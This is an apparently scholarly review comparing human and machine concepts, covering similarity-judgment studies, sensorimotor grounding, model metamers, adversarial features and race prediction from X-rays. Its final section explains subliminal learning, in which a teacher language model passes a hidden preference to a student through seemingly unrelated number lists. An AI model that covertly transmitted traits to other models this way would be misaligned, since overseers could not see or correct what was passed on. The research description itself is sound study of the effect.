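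Lens flare is an artifact that tends to appear in a photograph when the sun is near the edge of the frame, so it can help someone work out where the sun was. But the lens creates the bright rings, and a person standing beside the camera would not see them in the sky. If a car's camera system mistook a flare for headlights, the car might brake. Removing the flare would then change the car's behavior, just as intervening on a feature changes a model's. Such experiments are therefore a better answer to the charge of reification than to Buckner's question.

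It would be more informative to see whether networks with different designs and data sources respond to the same pattern, and whether people who learn the pattern get better at the task. Neither test is decisive, since networks of many designs may share an artifact, and an artifact can help with the task, as a flare helps locate the sun.

Even an artifact belongs in C_M if the machine uses it to group new cases. It is worth learning for someone who wants to predict the machine's mistakes, but it may mislead someone who hopes to learn medicine or physics from the machine, because the grouping may stop working when the equipment or the network changes.

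### How often people share a concept

Concepts can match more or less closely, but a set either contains something or does not. Hewitt and colleagues expect even the concepts that humans and machines seem to share to differ on inspection. If they are right, and any difference rules out a match, then C_M ∩ C_H is empty. The diagram therefore needs to allow some differences, and the variation between people's concepts is a natural guide to how much.

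Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured these differences for ten animals and ten American politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target, such as "finch." For each of 36 pairs of other items from the same category, participants chose which item was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

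Marti and colleagues then grouped the participants by their answers, using a statistical model that also estimated the number of groups. The model added a group only when doing so improved the fit enough to justify it. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, and the model allowed for the inconsistency in the rest, so the groups should not just reflect careless answers.

With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The number of variants can exaggerate disagreement, because nearly everyone might hold the same one. If a fraction p_i of people hold variant i, the chance that two random people share a variant is the sum of the p_i². This chance is 9% if eleven variants are equally common, but 64% if 80% of people hold one variant and 2% hold each of the other ten.

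In the real data, the chance was about 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. People were mostly unaware of this. Across most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

A second experiment used features instead of similarities. Another 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" for 105 adjectives, and the researchers found a similar number of variants. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

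Two birdwatchers could disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still identify every finch correctly, so these results do not mean that people constantly disagree about which birds are finches. By the working definition, the two birdwatchers share the concept of a finch but relate it differently to other concepts. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement in the second experiment may be about what the adjectives mean. They also expect that more questions would reveal more variants. How many people share a concept therefore depends partly on how finely researchers test for differences. The study's method of sorting people into groups would also draw boundaries between them even if the variation were gradual.

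People evidently communicate well enough despite this variation. *Avoiding Conflict*, a 2021 paper, examines how speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts. Words may also bring people's concepts closer together. *Mind Melds*, a 2024 study, reports that verbal labels increase the alignment between people's representations, and notes that people need at least some conceptual alignment to share a language. Learning from human words may make language models more human-like in the same way.

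### Redrawing the picture in degrees

The two circles are still useful if each concept in them has a degree of match. To calculate it, researchers would need a particular person, a particular model and a set of test cases. For each of the model's concepts, they would find the person's concept that sorts the cases most similarly and score how well the two agree.

The score has to allow for chance. Suppose that a model's concept applies to 100 of 1,000 chess positions, a player's concept also applies to 100, and 80 positions fall under both. The two concepts then disagree about only 40 positions, so they agree on 96%. But even unrelated concepts this rare would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of positions, mostly because neither applied. A standard correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

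(0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78

Whether 0.78 is high depends on how well people agree with each other. If two grandmasters' versions of the concept also score about 0.78, we have little reason to treat the machine's version as foreign. If they score 0.95, the machine's version differs in a way worth investigating. This comparison could test Hewitt and colleagues' suggestion that a machine's notion of sentiment differs from one person's in ways that another person's might not.

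Researchers can recover the three regions by choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the chess concept in the example is shared, and with 0.8 it is machine-only. To find human-only concepts, they would start from the person's concepts and look for the model's best match to each. Any claim about the size of a region would then have to state the threshold.

The result would also depend on the test cases. A model and a doctor might agree about nearly all ordinary patients but disagree about the few for whom a mistake would be fatal. An average over all patients would hide this, so a safety test should include many of these unusual cases. Results for one doctor might not hold for another, and further training could change the model's concepts.

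Counting concepts remains a problem when a tool can divide the same curve into five features or eight. Researchers can instead measure how much of the model's behavior the person's concepts together predict, which requires no list of the model's concepts. When researchers can specify a grouping, the degree of match also lets them define "alien" more clearly, as a grouping on which everyone's score would stay low however much practical help they received.

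## What people and models share, and what only people have

Most researchers compare human and model concepts by measuring representational alignment. They ask people and models which things are similar, then compare the answers. Matching concepts one by one would be slow, since a person and a model may each have thousands. Nobody can read a person's representations directly, so researchers often infer them from these similarity judgments. Some also try to increase alignment by changing the model. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this aim from measuring alignment.

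### The odd-one-out task

In the most common version, participants see three things and pick the one least like the other two. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra when the other two are a cat and a dog, but people disagree when the other two are a knife and a table. Participants aren't told whether to go by color, material or use, so their choices show what they consider important.

Most of the studies below use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of these objects, and people have judged 4.7 million triplets, less than half a percent. Researchers extrapolate from these answers by giving every object a score of zero or more on several dozen dimensions. The similarity S_ij of objects i and j is the sum, over all dimensions, of i's score times j's score. The probability that someone pairs i with j and rejects k is then

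exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

A computer adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the answers, while keeping most scores at or near zero. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so people name each one afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

Suppose there were only two dimensions, "metal" and "furnishing". The knife scores 1 and 0, the table 0 and 1, and the candelabra 1 and 1. The candelabra then has a similarity of 1 to both the knife and the table, and the knife and table have a similarity of 0 to each other. The formula predicts that 42% of people will pair the candelabra with the knife, 42% will pair it with the table, and 16% will pair the knife with the table. Even someone who knew these scores would guess wrong more than half the time. To find out how much people disagree, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets.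 They concluded that no method could predict more than about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Why bigger vision models did not agree more with people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave this task to a wide range of vision models. They treated the two images with the most similar activations as the model's pair and the third as its odd one out.

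How closely models agreed with people depended on their training task and data. Models with the same architecture but different training tasks differed substantially, and models trained on captioned images or on very large, varied collections generally came closest to people. Architecture and the number of parameters made no difference. Models that classified images more accurately hardly agreed more with people, with a correlation of only 0.10 between agreement and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

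*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests why. A model trained to classify images has to tell tabby cats from other cats and from raccoons, but its training doesn't directly reward it for placing tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. A larger model can therefore become a better classifier without arranging its categories as people do.

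Some of the disagreement arose because people and models weighted the same information differently. In the 2022 study, the researchers fitted a linear transformation to human choices and tested it on images they had held back. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions of a model's activations, but it can't add information. After this adjustment, the best models predicted 60–61.5% of human choices, compared with about 64% for dimensions fitted directly to people's answers. Food and animals were easy to recover from the activations, while sports equipment and royal objects were harder. The models trained on captioned images performed about equally well, though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap. They had not tried more flexible transformations, which might have recovered more.

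Fitting a model to human choices can also damage it. In the 2023 study, a simple transformation of this kind kept an image's nearest neighbor the same for only 12% of ImageNet images, and it made the models worse at other tasks. Random triplets rarely contain two breeds of dog, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories, and the transformation had no reason to preserve finer distinctions. The researchers therefore balanced two goals:

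(1 − α) × (misfit to human choices) + α × (change in which images are close together)

They also added a term that kept the transformation close to a simple rescaling. The new version preserved the nearest neighbor for 76% of images and matched human judgments almost as well as the first. It also made the models better at learning categories from a few examples and at spotting images that did not belong.

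This fits well with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on the overall arrangement, since the human judgments supplied an arrangement the models lacked. It doesn't show that the human arrangement is better in general, because several of the tests required sorting images into broad, human-defined categories, and human similarity judgments should help with those.

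### Agreeing for different reasons

Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. Asked to pick the odd one out from a strawberry, a tomato and a wrench, a person might pick the wrench because it isn't food, and a model might pick it because it is neither red nor round. Their choices would differ if the objects were a strawberry, a banana and a red ball, because the person would pick the ball and the model would pick the banana.

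Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences in VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often compare with human vision. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its activations and extracted dimensions with the same method they used for people. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

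Two raters, who did not know whether each dimension came from people or the network, judged whether it reflected mainly meaning, mainly appearance, or a mixture of both. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being an animal or a food. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

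Some dimensions seemed to be the same in people and the network. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the human labels for the network's dimensions still fit when the researchers highlighted the parts of an image that mattered or generated new images to maximize a dimension. The mismatch became obvious only when they looked at images that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. On the "animal" dimension, the network gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Ordinary interpretability methods had not revealed this because they were applied to the network alone.

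Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same object, but their choices depended on quite different dimensions. An overall agreement score counts these as successes.

Even the dimensions that many vision networks share predict people's choices poorly. In Mahner and colleagues' study of 162 vision models, the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

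### Language models and everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave about 4.7 million triplets of objects to GPT-3.5, as written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, as pictures. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model's answers, the same number that earlier research had found in people.

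The models' dimensions looked quite similar to people's. The researchers sorted objects into 18 categories with 83% accuracy using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% using Gemini's and 87% using people's. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transportation. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, while only the models had dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear.

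A dimension shows what matters to someone judging similarity, not every concept they have, so these lists are not the three regions of the diagram. Du and colleagues make this point about people, who know what a vegetable is but may treat vegetables simply as food when comparing them with trucks and owls. It also applies to the models. GPT-3.5 could tell a user that snow is white even if whiteness rarely affected how it grouped objects.

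The different levels of detail may reflect a trade-off that every system with limited memory faces. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids." The shorter version loses details but keeps what the person is likely to need. The paper compares how people and language models balance brevity against meaning, though it acknowledges that its measures don't directly capture every aspect of human abstraction. Two systems could compress equally and keep different things, so measuring the amount of compression leaves out an important part of the comparison. A model that shortened the Labrador description to "brown dog barking outdoors" would use about as many words as the person but leave out the danger to the children.

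Agreement also depends on whether researchers use a model's answers or its activations. Du and colleagues tried both with Qwen2-VL, an open model that processes images and text. Its answers correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.70, but its activations at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The results for language models mostly come from answers, while the older results for vision models come from activations, so the two aren't directly comparable.

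### What kind of training makes a language model agree with people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models, the largest with 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used the answers to build a map of the objects for each model, then rotated and scaled each map to fit the human map as closely as possible.

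The best predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Wider layers and the ability to handle longer texts also helped. Larger models tended to fit better (a correlation of 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors. They also compared versions of four models saved at successive stages of training. Learning from sample answers and from preferences between answers generally improved the fit, while a later stage of reinforcement learning had little effect.

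Instruction tuning may give models more human concepts, or it may make them better at answering the test questions. A model that has only learned to continue text might internally arrange objects much as people do and still answer those questions badly. Studdiford and colleagues used only the models' answers, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing activations before and after instruction tuning would help to do so.

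Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images as well as text made no difference by itself to how closely models agreed with people. Once they controlled for other factors, it predicted slightly worse agreement, though they tested few such models. In Du and colleagues' study, according to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models matched human choices better. The tests may explain the conflict, because Du and colleagues showed Gemini pictures, as earlier researchers had done with people, whereas Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only the names of the objects.

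Newer models do well on tests of this type. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, published in 2026, reports that ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly but not perfectly aligned with people's. Several open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters also did better than the much larger GPT-3.5. But the models had difficulty reproducing the variation between people. This variation matters because C_H belongs to a particular interpreter, and Marti and colleagues found many variants of even simple animal concepts, so a model could match the average of 12,000 people and still differ greatly from the person who has to understand it.

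### Concepts that depend on the senses and the body

A system that learns from text might lack any human concepts that come from having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words that people had already rated. Some ratings concerned emotion or how easy a word is to picture. Others concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much one experiences it by moving the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters.

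The researchers compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. Four models and seven ratings unrelated to the senses or movement gave 28 comparisons. In 16 of them, the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

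Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, came closer to people on ratings related to vision. They also came closer on ratings of touch and of how easy a word is to picture. The result for touch is plausible, since someone who sees the spines of a cactus can guess how they feel. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images, so comparing the two can't isolate what the images contributed. To do that, researchers would need to train the same model with and without images.

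People can sometimes acquire a concept even when they lack the sense used to perceive it. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born with little or no sight can have color concepts similar to those of sighted people. Answers from someone who can perceive a thing can make up for not perceiving it, as with attribute c in the odd-number example. Language provides such answers on a large scale because it contains reports by people who can see, smell and touch. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people acquire concepts both through the senses and from language alone.

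There is also evidence that models can learn much about human concepts from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined language models' internal representations as they inferred concepts from the text they were given. These representations settled into a structure that stayed much the same across contexts, predicted human judgments and resembled patterns of brain activity. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' findings, since a model could have the main structure of human concepts and still be poor at judging which ones involve the torso.

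Such weaknesses may also be easy to repair. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved the models' own ratings. The training may have taught the models to report information they already had, or it may have taught them something new.

### Knowing about a feeling without mentioning it

People connect even abstract words such as "justice" to feelings, situations and other people, so language models may have trouble with these words even though nobody can see or touch justice. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, make the same connections.

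Researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind, the same task psychologists had previously given people. They sorted the responses into four types: sensory or physical, emotional or internal, social, and merely verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states.

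The researchers also checked whether the same words led people and models to give the same types of response. For example, if "grief" makes people list more feelings than "theory" does, a model that responds as people do should show the same difference. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, and GPT-5.4's was 0.30, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

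The comparison with 0.97 somewhat exaggerates the gap between a model and any one person. That figure comes from comparing the averages of two groups, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. A single person who listed four properties per word would match the group less closely.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words directly, the gap mostly closed. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion, color or social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, close to the estimated human limit of 0.87, and here larger models did do better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human limit in the ratings but only 32% in the lists. So a model that seldom mentions feelings when asked about a word can still estimate quite well how emotional that word is.

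The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to search two small Gemma models and found features whose activity correlated with the human ratings, at 0.6 to 0.8 on most scales. Some features followed the human ratings more closely than the model's own stated ratings did. When the researchers strengthened a feature for social content, the model listed more social properties. The features also responded to some unrelated words, so they match the human categories only roughly.

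Instruction tuning had the opposite effect here to what Studdiford and colleagues found. Models without it matched people's lists moderately better, but they needed a few examples to do the task, and those examples may have influenced their answers. Instruction tuning may therefore bring a model's similarity judgments closer to people's while making its free associations less like theirs.

### How to tell that a concept is missing

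A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model may have the concept and not use it, or use it without being able to report it. From the lists alone, the models seemed to know little about the emotional side of abstract words, but the ratings showed that they knew more.

Passing a test can also be weaker evidence of a shared concept than it appears. Psychologists have published many of these human ratings, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Even if it hasn't, its success may cover only some of the cases to which a concept applies. A person who knows the smell of cinnamon can recognize it in a description and can also pick out the right jar with their eyes closed. A language model can rate "cinnamon" for smell exactly as people do and still have no way to sort the jars. The concept is shared if only words count as cases, but human-only if jars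 count too, at least until somebody connects the model to a chemical sensor and it learns to use the readings.

AlphaZero's lack of the concept of a tired opponent is a clearer example, because the evidence comes from the program's input and training rather than from a failed test. This kind of argument doesn't work for language models, because people have written about almost everything they have concepts for, including *jeong*.

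To show that a language model lacks a human concept, researchers would have to test it in several ways, search its activations for the concept, and then try to teach it the concept from examples. If a handful of examples were enough for it to handle new cases, the model would at least be capable of learning the concept. Failure after thousands of examples that people could learn from easily would be much better evidence that only people have the concept.

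## Distinctions that models make and people do not

Tests for human concepts can't reveal concepts that only machines have, so some researchers give people and a model the same inputs and look for those that only one of them can tell apart. Such a difference need not involve a concept. For example, many phone cameras register the infrared flash of a television remote control, which people can't see, but the cameras don't use it to sort anything. Under the working definition, a model has a concept only if it can apply the distinction to new cases.

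### Noise that a network classifies as a dog

Two physically different lights can look identical to a person. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and people can't tell the mixture from pure yellow light. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks.

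They recorded a network's activations at one layer as it processed a photograph, perhaps of a dog. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. Each later layer works only from the layers before it, so the rest of the network also responded as it had to the photograph. The researchers used the resulting image only if the network gave it the same label as the original photograph and its activations matched the original's far better than an unrelated photograph's would.

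People then sorted the photographs and the metamers into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from the early layers, which look much like the original photographs. They did worse with metamers from later layers, and were close to chance (about 6%) with those from the last layers of ten standard vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise, and the participants' answers had no reliable pattern. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

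Metamers show that the network treats a dog and a patch of noise as the same, though the difference is obvious to people. The network also makes a distinction that people don't, labeling one patch of noise "dog" and another "truck" where a person sees only two patches of noise. The network's concept of a dog therefore matches the human one well on photographs but badly on images that never occur in nature.

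Most of this mismatch seems to be specific to each network. When Feather and colleagues showed one network's late-layer metamers to other networks, those networks, like people, generally failed to recognize them. Across layers and models, people recognized the same metamers that other networks did. Training a network on images designed to fool it made its metamers more recognizable to people and to other networks, though never as recognizable as photographs.

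People might have similar quirks, but nobody can check, because building a person's metamers would require reading that person's brain activity in detail. Feather and colleagues doubt that human quirks explain the result, because changes in training considerably reduced the models' quirks, so a system evidently doesn't need them to recognize things.

Later work supports the idea that the quirks are specific to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of one network are unrecognizable, but reports that metamers built to match several networks at once can look natural. The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search that finds images even further from the original photograph. Other networks recognized these images far better than they recognized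 late-layer metamers of the same standard network. The images that a network treats as equivalent therefore include some recognizable ones, but a search that starts from noise may mostly find unrecognizable ones.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The slight changes that turn an image into an adversarial example make it look different to a network but not to people. Metamers are the reverse case, since people can tell them apart and a network can't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial changes alter patterns that do help to classify images.

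They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to every image x. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to every image:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

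Say that one feature has an average of 0.9 and the opponent can lower it by at most 0.2. Its average is then still at least 0.7, so the feature is robust. Another feature has an average of 0.5, but the opponent can lower it by 2, to −1.5. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust, because they are useful on ordinary images but misleading on altered ones. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps, robust or not.

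"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. The researchers took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a category at random, altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned the photograph to that category, and made it the new label. A person would see a dog labeled "ship", a truck labeled "frog" and so on, with no connection between pictures and labels.

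A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures and labels gave 95.3%.

Visible features in the altered pictures might have helped the network a little. To address this, a second version of the experiment assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would then call every real dog a cat and score zero. The network trained on these pictures scored 43.7%, so much of what it learned must have come from patterns that people had not noticed.

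These patterns are less specific to one network than metamers are. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a sixth network. Adversarial examples made for the sixth network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures. This suggests that the patterns are in the photographs and that different networks learn them.

This result comes closer than any other from outside a model to showing a concept that only machines have. The networks use the patterns to sort new photographs. The experiment also resembles Schut and colleagues' test of passing a concept to another agent, here a second network.

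However, the experiment shows only the combined effect of all the non-robust features, which may be a few reusable patterns or thousands of faint ones. It also doesn't answer the question Buckner raises in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) of whether such patterns are artifacts.

Some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such cases exist. An adversarial example alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned something people haven't.

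Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model that relies on non-robust features. That follows only if people can't learn the features. They call these features incomprehensible to humans but did not try to teach them to anyone.

### Whether people notice the same patterns

Some researchers have questioned whether people fail to see what fools a network. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They showed each pattern to 200 people with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another pattern, and asked which the network had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

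*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed how much this figure depends on the labels people can choose from. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people had to choose from all 48 labels, and on average they matched the network on about 10% of the images. Guessing would give 2%, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images or more.

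Dujmović and colleagues then ran the test with more difficult alternatives. For example, the network classified a pattern containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing orange shape. With alternatives like these, people's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random alternatives. Guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with 1,000 categories to choose from. People evidently used color and shape to rule out unlikely labels, but these features were not enough to identify the network's category.

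Those patterns are striking, unlike the faint changes that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested faint changes on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, they made two versions of a photograph, each altered to push networks toward a different wrong answer. For example, they might alter one version of an omelet photograph toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People could look at both for as long as they liked before choosing which was more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

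Even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the networks' favored version 52% of the time. A network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is small but reliable, since it came from 389 people and grew with larger changes. People's preference between the same two pictures changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted one.

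The difference between 52% and 85.3% is larger than it looks. If judgments were independent and equally reliable within each group, a majority vote would need about 1,700 human judgments to be right 95% of the time, but only five judgments as accurate as the network's.

So human vision does register something of these patterns, but someone who is right 52% of the time can't use them to sort pictures. By the working definition, that person doesn't have the network's concept. The concept may still be easier to learn than one that depends on something people can't perceive at all, like attribute c in the odd-number example, because human vision already responds to some of the same information as the network. Veerabadran and colleagues did not train their participants, so their result doesn't show whether it is easier.

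The type of network also mattered. In a direct comparison, people preferred pictures altered with a self-attention network, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, to those altered with a more traditional network. The self-attention network's changes followed the edges of objects more closely, so people may have been responding mainly to faint changes in shape, a cue they already use in ordinary vision.

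### Race in medical images

Patterns that people overlook can matter in practice. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally believed was almost impossible.

The researchers scored the networks by AUC. For Black patients, for example, this is the probability that a network rates a random image of a Black patient as more likely to show a Black patient than a random image of someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on another scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for Black patients. The score for mammograms was 0.81.

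Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using:

- Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and breast density and age together gave 0.61.
- Diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65.
- Clipping the brightest parts of the X-rays, to remove information about bone density, left scores of about 0.95.
- In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as good as the whole.
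- Networks still did well on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the pictures were X-rays.

They could not identify any feature or region of the images that explained the result. Perhaps no single feature does. Suppose that an image contains 400 independent cues, each pointing to the right one of two groups 55% of the time. Any one cue would be nearly useless alone, and removing it would make no visible difference, but a majority vote of all 400 would be right about 98% of the time. Real cues are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a network could be very accurate without using anything compact enough to name.

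People already have the concept of race, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social category rather than a biological one, and people supplied the labels. But only machines seem able to sort X-rays in a way that agrees with those labels. This way of sorting meets the working definition because it works on new patients at other hospitals. The evidence that people can't do it is weaker, since it rests mainly on what radiologists believed they could do. Showing that the skill is beyond people would require testing radiologists and then giving them practice with feedback. The same kind of study is the natural next step for the sex differences that networks detect in retinal photographs.

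The result does not hold equally well for every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between the groups. If so, the network's "race" feature in these videos is a mixture of characteristics that doctors already have concepts for.

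Gichoya and colleagues worry less about the ability itself than about how models might use it. Earlier research had found that diagnostic models make more errors for some racial groups. A common remedy is to remove the sensitive information from the images, but that is hard when nobody knows where in the images it is. They recommend checking a model's results separately for each group, which doesn't require understanding the feature.

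### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
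2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student what its favorite animal is, and check whether it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference often passed to the student, but that this largely required both models to start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also gave a mathematical reason, which a toy model with two weights, p and q, can illustrate. The model's answer to a number question is p + 2q, and its preference for cats is p. Both weights start at zero. The teacher has p = 1 and q = 0, so its answer to the number question is 1.

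A student whose weights start at zero and that learns to give the same answer ends up with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, because training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer. This strengthens the student's preference for cats, even though its training data contained nothing about cats. A different student that computes its number answer as −p + 2q reaches the same answer with p = −0.2 and q = 0.4, which weakens its preference for cats. Training on the numbers therefore passes on the teacher's preference only if the student's weights affect its outputs in the same way as the teacher's.

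Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found a similar explanation in real models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They suggest that such a vector both makes the model talk about cats, which would be recognizable in any model, and slightly shifts its choice of numbers in a way specific to that model.

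The trait is therefore a shared concept, because everyone knows what it is to like cats. People lack only the connection between cats and certain numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that part of the signal can simply be how often each number appears. The study replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any meaning in their order. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A person could also count how often each number appears, but the counts would not make them think of cats.

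Tang and colleagues also tested the condition about shared starting weights on many pairs of small models. They compared each student with control students taught by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favored the target animal more than every control did, and by how much.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
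|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of the students in the third row above every control. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is usually much weaker without them. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

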